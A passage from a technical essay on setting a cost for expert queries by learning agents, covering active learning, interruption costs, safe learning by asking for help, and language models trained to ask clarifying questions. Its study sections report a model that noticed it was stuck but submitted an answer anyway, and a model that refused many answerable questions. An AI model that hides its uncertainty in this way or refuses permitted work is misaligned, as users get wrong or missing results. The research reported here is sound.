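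The implied judgement matters when several projects share an expert. Suppose one project has the original five labels, another has the same five labels with values ten times as large, and each has a budget of two. If both measure reward in the same unit, moving one query from the first project to the second loses 4 and gains 30. If the second project's unit is a tenth of the size, the same move loses 4 and gains 3 in the first project's unit. Deciding whether to move the query therefore requires putting both projects' rewards on a common scale, because the budgets are the same in either case.

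## Putting a value on expert time

Suppose an expert who charges £100 an hour needs six minutes to judge one result, so a label costs £10. If one unit of task reward is worth £2, the query cost is

c = £10 / £2 = 5.

In general, c is the number of hours per label times the hourly cost of the expert's time, divided by the value of one unit of reward. In this example, one hour converts to 50 units of reward.

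Now suppose each query also interrupts the expert, who loses another four minutes getting back to other work. Each query then takes ten minutes and costs £16.67, so c rises to about 8.3. In the earlier 21-step example, the agent is indifferent between requesting the one useful label and going without it at c = 5, and it never requests it at c = 8.3. Under the earlier worst-case formula, the extra four minutes reduce the number of labels by about 29%.

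The value of a unit of reward matters as much as the expert's hourly rate. If a unit is worth £1, the £10 label has a query cost of 10, and if it is worth £4, the query cost is 2.5. This value is usually harder to find than the hourly rate, which is on the expert's invoice, because a slightly better treatment policy has no listed price.

### How precise the rate has to be

A rough conversion rate is often good enough. Suppose the true query cost is c, but the designer sets it to k × c. In the worst-case model, the agent then makes k^(−2/3) times the best number of queries and loses k^(1/3) times as much task reward. At the best number of queries, the task reward lost is twice the total query cost, so the agent's regret is

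(k^(−2/3) + 2k^(1/3)) / 3

times the lowest it could be.

| Cost used, relative to the true cost | Number of labels, relative to the best | Extra regret |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 4.6 | 86% |
| Half | 1.6 | 6% |
| Double | 0.63 | 5% |
| Ten times | 0.22 | 51% |

A designer who is unsure whether a unit of reward is worth £2 or £4 can therefore pick either and lose little. Errors of a factor of ten are worth some effort to avoid, and setting the cost too low does more harm than setting it too high by the same factor. These figures describe worst-case regret, and a particular problem can be more or less sensitive to the error.

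### Stating a rate

The most direct method is to ask whoever is responsible for the task how much time an improvement is worth. Xie and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone willing to spend 1,000 seconds to raise a program's accuracy by 0.01. Dividing 0.01 by 1,000 gives λ = 10⁻⁵ per second. At that rate, six minutes of an expert's time must raise accuracy by at least 0.0036, or 0.36 percentage points, to be worthwhile.

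Xie and colleagues treat this λ as a fixed part of the problem, supplied by whoever defines the problem. Researchers shouldn't adjust it to make their results look better, because it determines how those results are scored. Stating the rate also makes it easy to inspect, so anyone who thinks 1,000 seconds is too much for a percentage point can object.

But a single rate gives every improvement of the same size the same value. Going from 98% to 99% accuracy halves the number of errors, while going from 50% to 51% removes one error in fifty. A clinic that can use a test only if it is at least 95% accurate gains nothing from going from 90% to 91% and a great deal from going from 94% to 95%. Xie and colleagues suggest an S-shaped transformation of the error for users whose preferences change sharply around such a threshold. The designer then states a rate for the transformed score instead of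 for accuracy.

It is also unclear how reliably people can state such rates. Xie and colleagues themselves chose the rates in their experiments instead of asking users.

### Errors and labels in one currency

Using money as the common unit lets a designer work out the cost of labelling and the cost of errors separately. In *Selective Supervision*, Kapoor, Horvitz and Basu (2007) built a program that classified voicemail messages, for example by whether the caller was personally close to the recipient. Someone had to listen to a message to label it, so they set the labelling cost at $0.01 per second of audio. They set the cost of each misclassified message at $10, which made one error equivalent to labelling 1,000 seconds of audio.

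The program chose which message to label next by estimating the total cost of errors with and without the new label. For an unlabelled message with a probability p of belonging to one of the two classes, the estimated error cost is $20 × p(1 − p). This is $5 when the two classes are equally likely (p = 0.5) and $1.80 when one is much more likely (p = 0.9). A label on one message also changes the program's predictions for others, so the label's net value is the expected fall in error costs across all messages minus the cost of listening. Once every remaining label has a negative net value, the program can stop, although valuing one label at a time can make it stop too early.

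Kapoor and colleagues tested this on 207 messages that one person had received over eight months. The program started with two labelled messages and selected 20 more to be labelled. The table compares its average results over 20 runs with those of random selection.

| Task | Accuracy, chosen labels | Accuracy, random labels | Total cost, chosen labels | Total cost, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
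| Is the caller close? | 72.9% | 67.8% | $518.50 | $635.00 |
| Is the caller on a mobile phone? | 66.9% | 63.0% | $632.20 | $727.60 |
| Is the message urgent? | 53.2% | 53.2% | $899.50 | $913.00 |

The differences in the first two rows are statistically significant, but those for urgency are not. The experiment is weak evidence about the exchange rate, however, because labelling cost so little compared with errors that doubling its price would have changed the total only slightly. In the first row, an error rate of 27.1% on the 185 unlabelled messages accounts for about $500 of the $518.50.

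Kapoor and colleagues don't consider the need for a common currency a serious restriction, since real-world conversions can turn different currencies into a single measure. Tomanek and Hahn (2010) take the opposite view in *A Comparison of Models for Cost-Sensitive Active Learning*. They trained a program to find the names of people, places and organisations in newspaper articles, and they call its utility scores and the annotators' time in seconds "clearly incommensurable".

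The two groups disagree mostly because they measured different things. Kapoor and colleagues measured a label's benefit in avoided errors, which someone can price. Tomanek and Hahn's scores measured how unsure the program was about a sentence. Uncertainty has no price of its own, because its importance depends on what someone will do with the program's output. A designer who wants to express a label's benefit in money therefore has to start from outcomes, such as recovered patients or misrouted calls.

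Some errors can also cost more than others. In an artificial example, Kapoor and colleagues made one kind of mistake ten times as costly as the other. The most valuable labels were then those for uncertain cases that probably belonged to the class that was more costly to misclassify.

### The price of waiting

Waiting for an expert's answer may also delay a decision. Chick and Gans include the cost of delay in *Economic Analysis of Simulation Selection Problems*, which studies managers who simulate a project before deciding whether to build it. Each simulation run gives a noisy estimate of the project's net present value, its total profit after discounting future amounts. More runs make a mistake less likely, but they cost money and postpone the profits.

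In the main example, a run takes 20 minutes, its results have a standard deviation of $10 million, and the firm discounts future profits by 10% a year. A 20-minute delay reduces the project's value by about 0.00038%, which is $3.80 for a project worth $1 million. If the computer time for a run costs $1, the delay costs nearly four times as much. For a project worth $100,000, the delay costs only $0.38, which is less than the computer time.

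This affects when the manager should stop simulating and build:

| Average result so far | Time until building is best, free runs | Time until building is best, $1 per run |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 9.2 days | 6.3 days |
| $100,000 | 274 days | 44.2 days |

The price of a run matters much more for the smaller project. If each run costs $1 and abandoning the project costs nothing, the manager should never do more than 5,120 runs, or about 71 days of simulation. Likewise, if an agent's expert takes a week to reply and its task has to wait for the answer, the designer should add the value of the lost week to the expert's fee.

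Chick and Gans also consider whether to build the simulation tool at all, which would take three months and $250,000. If the manager's best guess is that the project is worth nothing, give or take $5 million, the option to simulate adds $1.7 million to the expected value. If the best guess is $4 million with the same uncertainty, the option adds only $250,000, and if it is above about $5.1 million, the manager should build the project without simulating it. Recruiting and training an expert is a similar one-off expense. It should affect the decision to involve an expert, but once the money is spent, it shouldn't affect the cost of each query.

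### When pay misstates the cost

An hourly fee is the right cost only if the buyer can get exactly as many minutes as needed at that fee and those minutes have no other effects. The table shows how c changes when either condition fails, with a unit of reward still worth £2.

| Situation | Cost of one more label | c |
|---|---|---|
| Six minutes at £100 an hour | £10.00 | 5 |
| The same, plus four minutes of task-switching per label | £16.67 | 8.3 |
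| The same, but ten labels share one interruption | £10.67 | 5.3 |
| Six minutes of overtime at £150 an hour | £15.00 | 7.5 |
| Salaried expert with nothing else to do | £0 | 0 |
| Salaried expert whose other work is worth £300 an hour | £30.00 | 15 |

The last two rows have the same payroll cost because the employer has already committed to the salary, and another label doesn't change it. But labeling takes time the expert could have spent on other work, which economists call an opportunity cost. If a hospital charges its agent based on a consultant's salary, the agent will request too few labels when the consultant is idle and too many when patients are waiting.

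Saar-Tsechansky and Provost, in *Active-Learning for Decision-Making*, describe opportunity costs and other non-wage costs for firms that learn about their customers by making them offers. A firm that shows an experimental offer to a random sample of website visitors may lose the chance to show them an offer it already knows to be profitable. It may also have to pay customers to reveal their preferences, and some react badly to being asked.

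Paying an expert to be on call raises a similar problem. If an expert charges £800 to be available for an eight-hour day and answers 20 queries, each answer costs £40 on average, which would give c = 20. But the fee is the same whether the agent makes 20 queries or 21. The £800 should determine whether to book the expert for the day. Once the expert is booked, the cost of another query is the extra effort or delay it causes. A person setting the varying query cost that Krueger and colleagues suggest could raise it when the expert is busy and lower it when the expert is free.

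Fatigue can raise the effective cost of a label even if the expert takes no longer to give it. An expert who is right 95% of the time in the morning and 80% of the time in the evening charges the same for both labels. But the agent needs about 2.25 evening labels to learn as much as from one morning label, as shown below in the calculation for labels of different quality. In effect, c rises from 5 to about 11.

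Labels also vary in how long they take. Xie and colleagues replace an unknown cost with its expected value, which can be well above the typical value. They model the logarithm of the cost as normally distributed, so the expected cost is exp(μ + σ²/2), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm. If the median label takes six minutes and σ is 1, the average label takes 9.9 minutes. A designer who asked the expert how long a typical case takes, and based c on the answer of six minutes, would set c about 40% too low.

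An average time measured on randomly chosen cases can also be too low, because the agent doesn't choose its queries at random. Tomanek and Hahn cite a 2005 study by Hachey and colleagues, which found that the examples an active learning program selected were harder to annotate on average than random ones. The designer should time the expert on cases like those the agent will ask about.

### Asking people what an interruption costs

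The four minutes of task-switching in the example were an assumption. In *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, Horvitz and Apacible, researchers at Microsoft, tried to measure the cost of interruptions. They asked people how many dollars they would pay to avoid each kind of interruption, such as a phone call or a silent alert, in each kind of situation. They report that people were comfortable giving dollar amounts.

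A computer then uses calendar entries, keyboard and mouse activity, a microphone and a camera to estimate what the person is doing. The expected cost of an interruption is the average amount the person would pay to avoid it, weighted by the probability of each possible situation. Suppose a doctor would pay £20 to avoid an interruption while seeing a patient and £2 while doing paperwork. If the doctor is with a patient with probability 0.7, the expected cost is 0.7 × £20 + 0.3 × £2 = £14.60. Adding the £10 for the label itself gives £24.60, or c = 12.3. If the agent waits until the doctor is certainly doing paperwork, c falls to 6.

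To train such a model, a person watches a video of their own office and marks when an interruption would have had a low, medium or high cost. One participant's five hours of recordings contained 202 changes between these levels, or about one every 93 seconds. A query cost fixed for a whole day misses most of this variation.

*Bayesphone* (Horvitz, Koch and colleagues, 2005) applied the idea to deciding whether a mobile phone should ring during meetings. A model trained on 559 of one user's past appointments correctly predicted the user's own rating of the cost of a call for 81 of 100 other appointments. It correctly predicted whether the user would attend for 92 of them.

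The phone can also ask in advance whether the user will attend a meeting, much as an agent can pay for a label. Suppose the expected number of calls during the meeting is one. Sending a call to voicemail costs $4, while letting it ring costs $10 if the user attends and $1 otherwise. If the user is equally likely to attend or not, ringing has an expected cost of $5.50, so without asking, the phone would use voicemail. If it asks, it can use voicemail when the user attends and ring otherwise, for an average cost of $2.50. The answer is therefore worth $1.50, and the phone should ask only if disturbing the user with the question costs less than that. If the expected number of calls is four, the answer is worth $6.

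Two members of the research team used the phone for four months, but Horvitz and colleagues did not formally test whether it improved their lives. Willingness to pay is also a flawed measure. The amounts are hypothetical, and a well-paid surgeon may name a higher figure than a nurse for an equally harmful interruption. An interruption may also harm someone other than the person interrupted, such as a distracted doctor's patient, who might pay far more than £20 to prevent it.

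An agent that can wait can also defer its queries. *Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, 2005) studies bounded deferral, in which a system holds back a message for up to a fixed time to make it less disruptive. Deferring queries also lets several share one interruption, as in the third row of the cost table above. Deferral is worthwhile only if it saves more than the agent loses by acting without the labels in the meantime.

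### Choices between reward and hours

People who can't say how much reward an hour of expert time is worth may still be able to choose between complete outcomes. Suppose one plan earns 1,000 units of reward and uses 20 hours of expert time, while another earns 1,100 units and uses more time. The designer varies the second plan's hours. If the person in charge prefers the second plan when it uses 21.5 hours but prefers the first when the second uses 22.5, then 100 units of reward are worth between 1.5 and 2.5 hours. An hour is therefore worth between 40 and 67 units, and a six-minute label has a query cost between 4 and 6.7 units.

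This method doesn't require putting a money value on either the expert's time or the reward, so it suits tasks whose rewards have no market price. The person can also consider factors that a wage leaves out, such as how hard it is to find another specialist. The designer can check for consistency by repeating the question with different starting points. Someone who would give two hours for 100 units at the start of a project but only ten minutes for the same gain at the end may have a good reason, such as a performance threshold, or may just be guessing.

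The options have to describe consequences the person understands. A choice between 1,000 and 1,100 units of reward means little if nobody can say what a unit is. If the reward comes from a model trained on comparisons, the designer first has to translate the units into something visible, such as the number of patients treated correctly. A project manager, the expert and the patients may also all give different rates.

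### The value of an hour's next best use

If the supply of expert time is fixed, the designer can use the shadow price of that time. Suppose a hospital has ten specialist hours a week for labelling, enough for 100 six-minute labels, and its projects could use 150. It ranks the labels by value and finds that the 100th is worth about 12 units of reward. The right query cost for every project is about 12, even if the specialists' pay implies a cost of 5. If demand falls to 80 labels, the shadow price is zero, regardless of the specialists' pay.

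If the shadow price is 12 and more specialist hours are available at 5 per label, the hospital should buy them. If it can't hire specialists at any reasonable rate, 12 reflects a label's cost to the hospital better than their pay does.

This method assumes much of what the designer wants to find out, because the hospital must already know what the labels are worth and have a common scale for the rewards of all its projects. The answer also depends on the ten hours, which somebody had to choose. Xie and colleagues (2024) treat λ as a unit conversion only when costs count against the score. With a fixed budget, the designer tunes λ to match the budget. A λ tuned this way shows what an hour is worth given that budget, so it can't justify the budget itself.

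### Picking a point on a curve

The designer can avoid stating a rate by plotting the reward an agent earns against the expert time it uses and letting someone choose a point on the curve. Tomanek and Hahn drew such curves using 3,113 sentences whose annotation times they had recorded, and averaged 20 runs of each method. The table shows the annotation time each method needed to reach a score of 0.85 on a measure that combines how many names the program finds with how many of its finds are correct.

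| Method | Annotation time | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | over 6,060 seconds | none |
| Cost-sensitive selection, whole sentences | 3,410 seconds | 44% |
| Cost-sensitive selection, only the uncertain words | 2,806 seconds | 54% |

The curves show how much time each method saves without converting seconds into performance, but the unit on the horizontal axis still matters. An earlier version of the last method needed over 80% fewer labeled words than random selection, but the words it left for the annotator were the difficult ones. Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2008) find in *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation* that the best selection method depends on how cost is measured. In their study, active learning needed 77% fewer hours than random selection to label the grammatical roles of words with 96.5% accuracy.

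Picking a point on the curve implies a range of rates. In the earlier PointMaze results of Driss and colleagues, someone who chooses 16 comparisons over 12 or 20 values the expert time for one comparison at between 3.5 and 11.8 points. If the same person would choose 20 in an identical task for another department, they value the two departments' time differently, perhaps without noticing.

The drawback is that the designer needs the curve before choosing from it, and drawing the curve for a new task requires the labels the designer was trying to save. Results from a similar task or a small pilot can help, but the earlier comparison of recorded simulation tasks showed that the number of labels needed can differ more than tenfold between tasks.

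Tomanek and Hahn also tested ways for the program to balance performance and time without a common unit. One method was to reject any sentence that would take longer than a fixed limit. The program's best possible score was 0.88 with a 15-second limit but 0.84 with a 7.5-second limit, because the rule also excluded long sentences that would have been worth the time. Another method was to rank the sentences separately by usefulness and by time, then combine the ranks. With equal weights, the program did no better than random selection. Giving usefulness three times the weight of time worked well early on and poorly later.

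The remaining approach, dividing usefulness by time, avoids an exchange rate between the two but can still need a meaningful scale for usefulness. With the raw usefulness scores, it did worse than random selection. The scores put sentences in a sensible order but didn't measure how much more useful one was than another. Tomanek and Hahn therefore replaced each score u with e^(20u), so that a sentence with a score of 0.9 counts as 7.4 times as useful as one with 0.8, instead of 1.125 times. With these scores, the method beat selection that ignored costs. Tomanek and Hahn suspect that uncorrected scores also explain why Settles and colleagues, who tested the same ratio in 2008, often got worse results with it than when they ignored costs.

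### Many quick labels or a few careful ones

After setting a price on an expert's hour, the designer has to decide what kind of labels to spend it on. In *Towards Anytime Active Learning*, Ramirez-Loaiza, Culotta and Bilgic let the learning program limit how long an expert spends on each label. A shorter limit gives more labels of lower quality for the same total time.

Suppose each label records whether a treatment worked and is correct with probability p. Wrong labels make two treatments look more alike, shrinking the apparent difference in their success rates to 2p − 1 times the true difference. The number of labels needed to detect a difference is inversely proportional to its square, so when success rates are near one half, n such labels are worth roughly n × (2p − 1)² perfect ones. A label that is right 95% of the time counts as about 0.81 of a perfect label, and one that is right 80%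 of the time counts as about 0.36.

Suppose an expert can give a careful label, right 95% of the time, in six minutes, or a quick label, right 80% of the time, in two. In an hour, the expert can give ten careful labels, worth 8.1 perfect ones, or 30 quick labels, worth 10.8, so the quick labels are better. If the four minutes of task-switching are added to each label, the expert can give only six careful labels, worth 4.9, or ten quick ones, worth 3.6, so the careful labels are better. A designer who leaves out task-switching time can therefore choose the wrong kind of label as well as the wrong number.

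The same calculation applies to hiring cheaper people. If an expert's label costs £10 and is right 95% of the time, it is worth 0.81 perfect labels. The same £10 buys ten labels at £1 each, which are worth more in total if the cheaper annotators are right more than about 64% of the time. At 70% accuracy, the ten labels are worth 1.6 perfect labels, and at 60% they are worth 0.4.

This assumes that the cheap annotators make independent mistakes. If they share a bias, the designer can use some expert labels to measure it. Suppose the goal is to estimate how often a treatment works with a budget of £1,000, treating the expert's labels as correct:

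1. Cheap annotators label 384 cases, for £384, and the designer takes the average.
2. A cheap annotator and an expert both label another 56 cases, for £616, and the designer averages the expert's label minus the cheap one.
3. The designer adds the two averages. If the cheap annotators are too generous by five percentage points, the second average is about −0.05 and cancels the bias.

If the success rate is near one half and the two kinds of annotator disagree on one case in 16, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.042, compared with 0.050 from spending the whole £1,000 on 100 expert labels. If they disagree on a quarter of cases, even the best split with this method gives 0.068, so the designer should buy only expert labels. A small pilot with both kinds of annotator would show which disagreement rate applies.

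This split also assumes that the designer can buy more expert time. If specialists can spare only four hours, the designer should use the shadow price of their time instead of the £10 fee, which shifts more of the work to the cheap annotators.

### Harms that nobody wants to price

Some people object to any conversion rate when the reward includes serious harm. They think a hospital should not weigh a patient's injury against a doctor's time, and that any formula that does so is wrong.

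The usual reply is that anyone who sets a finite budget makes the same trade implicitly. Suppose one hospital department stops checking treatments when another £10 label would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a serious injury. It has declined to pay £100,000 per injury prevented. If another department keeps checking until the chance is 1 in 1,000,000, it is paying up to £10 million per injury prevented. The hospital has to work out both rates to see that moving some hours from the second department to the first would prevent more injuries with the same staff.

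Giving the harm infinite weight doesn't help either. Any label with some chance of preventing an injury would then be worth any number of hours, so the agent would query almost everywhere and could not tell urgent queries from trivial ones. A high but finite weight directs the expert's time to the cases where a mistake would be worst, as in the artificial example by Kapoor and colleagues.

The reply is right that a trade takes place, but it doesn't show that the hospital accepts the implied price. A hospital with only one qualified specialist may stop at 1 in 10,000 because the specialist has no more hours, and it might pay £1 million per injury prevented if it could. The £100,000 would then reflect a shortage of specialist time. The reply also leaves open who sets the rate. If a company saves its own money by exposing other people to risk, having to stop checking somewhere doesn't make its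 choice fair to them.

Another version of the objection is that rules should replace prices. A hospital could forbid the agent to give a dangerous drug until an expert has approved it, whatever the query cost. Such a rule is often sensible and removes the worst cases from the calculation, but it also uses expert time. If 120 patients a week need approval for the drug and the specialists can review only 100, the queue grows by 20 patients every week, and some of them may be harmed while they wait. The hospital then has to hire more specialists, relax the rule or decide who waits, and each option still requires it to weigh harm to patients against expert time.

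## Whether the agent itself should bear the cost

A designer who has assigned a cost c to each expert query must still decide whether to include it in the agent's reward. Subtracting c from the reward during training teaches the agent to weigh each query against its cost. Alternatively, the designer can leave the reward unchanged and let an outside procedure, such as a fixed rule, a second program or a person, allocate the expert's time.

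Charging the agent works for an ideal planner, but some learning algorithms respond to any charge by never querying.

### Learners that never query

Temporal-difference learning is one of the most common methods in reinforcement learning. The agent keeps an estimate of the total future reward for each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate towards the reward it has just seen plus its estimate for the next state.

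Suppose such an agent faces the 21-step example with c = 1. Taking the unknown action earns the same task reward and leads to the same next state whether or not the agent queries, so its estimate for querying settles 1 lower. The label is worth 5, but that gain comes from better choices on later steps, and the agent never credits it to the query. As Schulze and Evans point out, a temporal-difference learner therefore learns to avoid every query. Cutting c to 0.001 doesn't help, because querying still looks worse by 0.001.

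Optimism, which failed in the earlier corridor with two coins, and Thompson sampling fail for a different reason. Thompson sampling draws one possible set of rewards at random from the posterior, and both methods plan as if their guess about the rewards were true. An agent that already knew every reward would gain nothing from a label, so the best plan under that guess never includes a query.

The remedy is to plan over beliefs, treating what the agent knows as part of its state. Taking an action with a query then leads to a different state than taking it without one, and the planner can compare the two futures. Schulze and Evans's planner does this, and they explain why the older planner in their bandit tests rarely queried. The older planner's simulations chose later actions using a learner trained only on real labels. With few real labels, that learner made poor use of simulated ones,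 so queries looked worthless and the planner requested few real labels. Their planner also trains the learner on simulated labels.

A simpler remedy is to take the decision to query away from the learner. Schulze and Evans do this with a rule that queries every action the first few times the learner takes it. After they tuned both methods for randomly generated environments, a temporal-difference learner with this rule averaged 55.7 on 25 such environments, against 60.2 for the planner.

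A budget removes the immediate penalty for querying, but these learners still don't learn that labels are useful. A temporal-difference learner now assigns the same value to querying and not querying, so it chooses between them arbitrarily and has no incentive to save queries. Adding the remaining budget to its state changes little, because the task gives the same reward whether ten queries remain or none. The learner may use its whole budget on forced moves.

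### Errors the agent can't foresee

An agent that plans well can still leave its worst mistakes unlabelled. The argument for this has three steps:

1. An agent that pays for queries asks only when it expects the answer to improve its later choices by more than c.
2. That expectation comes from the agent's own beliefs, so an agent with mistaken beliefs may expect no improvement.
3. The agent therefore doesn't query the actions about which it is confidently wrong, and without labels it stays wrong.

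Suppose an agent prescribes a drug that it believes is harmless. If the drug is harmful, one label would reveal this and save 10,000 units of reward. The medical evidence justifies a 1% probability of harm, which makes the label worth 100. But the agent starts with a prior probability of 0.01%, so it values the label at 1 and doesn't ask for it when a query costs c = 5.

The first step follows from what it means to respond correctly to a price. The second is a claim about real agents, and Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for it in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They took 300 programming and database tasks and hid, made vague or contradicted several essential details in each. Models could ask a simulated colleague for the missing details, but first had to notice that they needed them.

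On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 86% with full information and 5% when it had to ask for missing details, of which it obtained 14%. Claude Opus 4.6 obtained 61% of the details, and the share of tasks it solved fell from 91% to 39%. The GPT models mostly failed by acting confidently on wrong beliefs, as the argument predicts. Claude Opus 4.6 often had a different problem, which better awareness of uncertainty would not be enough to fix. In 45% of what the researchers classed as its alignment failures, it recognised in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

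The same argument applies if the agent has a fixed budget instead of a per-query cost. The agent would use its queries on the labels it values most, and it would rank the drug near the bottom. An outside procedure has the same problem if it relies on the agent's confidence to decide when to call the expert.

### Checks the agent doesn't choose

The most direct reply is to have the expert judge some actions at random, regardless of what the agent expects. How well this works depends on how common the error is. Suppose the expert checks 1% of 10,000 steps, or about 100 labels, at a cost of 500 when c = 5. If an error affects one step in 20, the expert has an over 99% chance of seeing it at least once. If it affects one step in 1,000, the chance is just under 10%. Raising that to 90% would require checking about 21% of the steps, at a cost of about 10,300.

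The designer should usually keep the cost of these checks out of the agent's reward. If every step is equally likely to be checked, including the cost lowers the expected reward by the same amount at each step, which matters only if the agent controls the length of the run. But if the expert checks risky actions more often, the agent may avoid those actions because of the cost, even when they are right.

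Another reply is to set a minimum number of queries, which guarantees some labels even from an agent that would otherwise never ask. But the agent still chooses which labels to request. If it can request 50 other labels that it values at 2 each, it will meet a minimum of 50 before it asks about the drug. A minimum also wastes the expert's time on runs where the agent already knows enough.

The designer could instead lower the query cost where the stakes are high. If queries about drugs cost the agent 0.5 instead of 5, it will request the label that it values at 1. But the expert's time still costs 5, so the designer also bears the cost of many drug queries that are really worth less than that. Someone also has to identify the high-stakes decisions in advance. And an agent that is certain the drug is safe values the label at zero, so it won't ask at any positive cost.

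### Asking before an irreversible mistake

A reward label describes an action the agent has already taken, so it comes too late if the first mistake is fatal. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do before it acts. The agent's score is its probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run, and it never observes how risky its actions were.

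Their first result is that, in the worst case, a catastrophe becomes almost certain if the share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls towards zero as the run gets longer. This is true even if the mentor would always avoid the catastrophe. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own safe action. The agent can't use advice about one section to learn about the others, so it has to guess in most of them.

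For example, suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks about only a few sections. In a typical version of the construction, a wrong guess carries at most a 1 in 20,000 risk of catastrophe, and guessing adds an average risk of 1 in 80,000 per step. Over a million steps, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−12.5), or less than 1 in 200,000.

The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are not catastrophic. The agent gives more weight to policies that fit the mentor's past answers and usually follows one of them. It asks for help in two situations:

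- It asks at random, with a fixed probability at each step. This limits how often it would choose the wrong action.
- It asks when the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take. This limits the harm from any single wrong choice.

As the run gets longer, the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks both approach zero. But that share can fall very slowly. Over a million steps, the formula for the random questions gives a rate of 10% if each situation is described by one number, and 72% if it is described by ten.

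*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces these rates to about 3% and 53% and extends the approach to agents that must earn a high reward as well as stay safe. The agent receives no penalty per question in either paper. The 2025 paper treats questions and regret as separate objectives because "it is unclear how to choose the tradeoff parameter", which is another term for the conversion rate.

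Both algorithms need a measure of similarity that reflects risk. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. But if the risk jumped at 3 mm, an agent that compared only sizes would treat a dangerous case as familiar. Asking random questions at the rates above gives some protection against this.

### Language models that pay to ask

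Language models can avoid the problem that temporal-difference learners face. A model's input includes the conversation so far, so the answer to a question becomes part of its later input. If training scores the whole conversation, a question that leads to a better final answer can raise the score by more than asking lowers it. In the experiments below, the models ask for missing information or for an expert's answer, not for reward labels, and other programs play the users and experts.

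Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a model to adapt to a penalty for clarifying questions stated in its instructions. Its score was its accuracy, from 0 to 100, minus the penalty for any question it asked and a further penalty for each word of its answer. If the penalty for a question was 20, asking was worthwhile only if it raised expected accuracy by more than 20 points. For each request and penalty, they sampled many conversations and found the sequence of actions with the best average score across the possible meanings of the request. Averaging across meanings avoids rewarding a lucky guess. They then trained the model on good examples of that sequence.

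The table shows how often the trained model asked on a set of questions, many of them ambiguous, compared with two larger models that were given only the instructions.

| Model | Price 0 | Price 2 | Price 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained with prices | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructions only | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, instructions only | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% |

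Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often as questions became more expensive. The trained model asked less often and adjusted smoothly to prices it had not seen in training. It was less reliable on individual requests. When raising the price from 0 to 20 changed whether a question was worthwhile, the model changed its decision correctly in 45% of cases on this dataset and 62% on another.

Telling an agent the cost of help without training it on that cost can completely fail to deter it from asking. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026), seven open-weight models could answer multiple-choice questions alone or consult an expert. A correct answer earned 1 point, and each consultation deducted a stated amount. At the largest deduction, 1.5 points, even a correct expert answer scored at most −0.5, while a wrong answer without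 help scored 0. The models still consulted the expert on 21% to 94% of questions. In four of them, raising the deduction from 0 to 0.1 points increased the consultation rate by 12 to 14 percentage points.

The models could read the numbers but had trouble combining them. In a separate test with stated accuracies and costs, they chose the option with the higher expected score only 59% to 69% of the time. When the researchers supplied both expected scores, this rose to between 83% and almost 100%. Training three of the models reduced the points they lost through poor decisions by 59% to 87% on new questions at prices seen in training. At higher prices, two of the three still lost fewer points than before training, but the smallest lost more.

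Models can also ask too little when there is no penalty for asking. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a model that initially never asked questions. With the accuracy of the final answer as its main reward and no penalty for a proper question, it learned to ask on only 8.7% of ambiguous requests. The researchers then added a reward for informative questions, a bonus of 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and a penalty of 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. The rate rose to 87.3%, but the model also asked on 26% of clear requests, up from 3.5%. This method requires someone to label ambiguous requests in advance, which is impossible for errors nobody has foreseen.

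Other researchers use similar rewards. Trinh and colleagues gave a model 0.3 for each useful question and subtracted 0.1 for each useless one. With these two rewards alone, asking a question raises the expected reward if the question has more than a 25% chance of being useful. They also rewarded the model for the share of missing details it found. After training on 120 tasks, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. *Beyond Passive Critical Thinking* (2025) subtracts 0.5 when a model asks for information it doesn't need.

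*PACT* (2026), which trains a robot assistant, combines a price with a budget. The robot earns 1 for correctly acting without a question, 1 − c for a necessary question, −c for an unnecessary one and −1 for failing to ask when it should have. If it believes a question is necessary with probability p, asking has an expected reward of p − c, and not asking has one of 1 − 2p. It should therefore ask only if

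p > (1 + c)/3.

The threshold for p is 1/3 when c is zero and 1/2 when c is 0.5. It is above zero even when questions are free because an unnecessary question forfeits the reward for acting alone. A robot that wrongly estimates p at 0.1 won't ask at any c, even zero. Once the robot is in use, it also has a daily limit on questions.

Removing the penalty altogether also has a drawback. *Abstain-R1* (2026) studies a related choice, in which a model can decline to answer. With no penalty for declining answerable questions, the model declined far too many of them. A penalty of 1 gave higher accuracy and fewer mistaken refusals than a penalty of 0.5.

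### Letting another program decide

An outside procedure can be very simple. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026), a program calls a human expert after the agent has failed a set number of times. Raising this number saves the expert's time. On an easy task, making a wooden sword, the agent always succeeded with thresholds of up to five failures. On a harder one, making a stone pickaxe, its success rate fell sharply when the threshold was above three, because the agent could get into situations it couldn't recover from. Such a rule also depends on visible failures, so it wouldn't consult a doctor about a harmful drug that seemed to be working.

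The outside procedure can also be trained. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) trained a separate program to decide at each step whether the agent or an expert should act. Using the expert reduced only this program's reward, by a fraction of the average reward per step, so the penalty scaled with the rewards. They compared 23 methods, including one that called the expert at random, in 19 environments. No method was consistently the best, and all fell well short of the best possible decisions. Applying the penalty to a separate program protects the agent's training, but deciding when to call the expert remains difficult.

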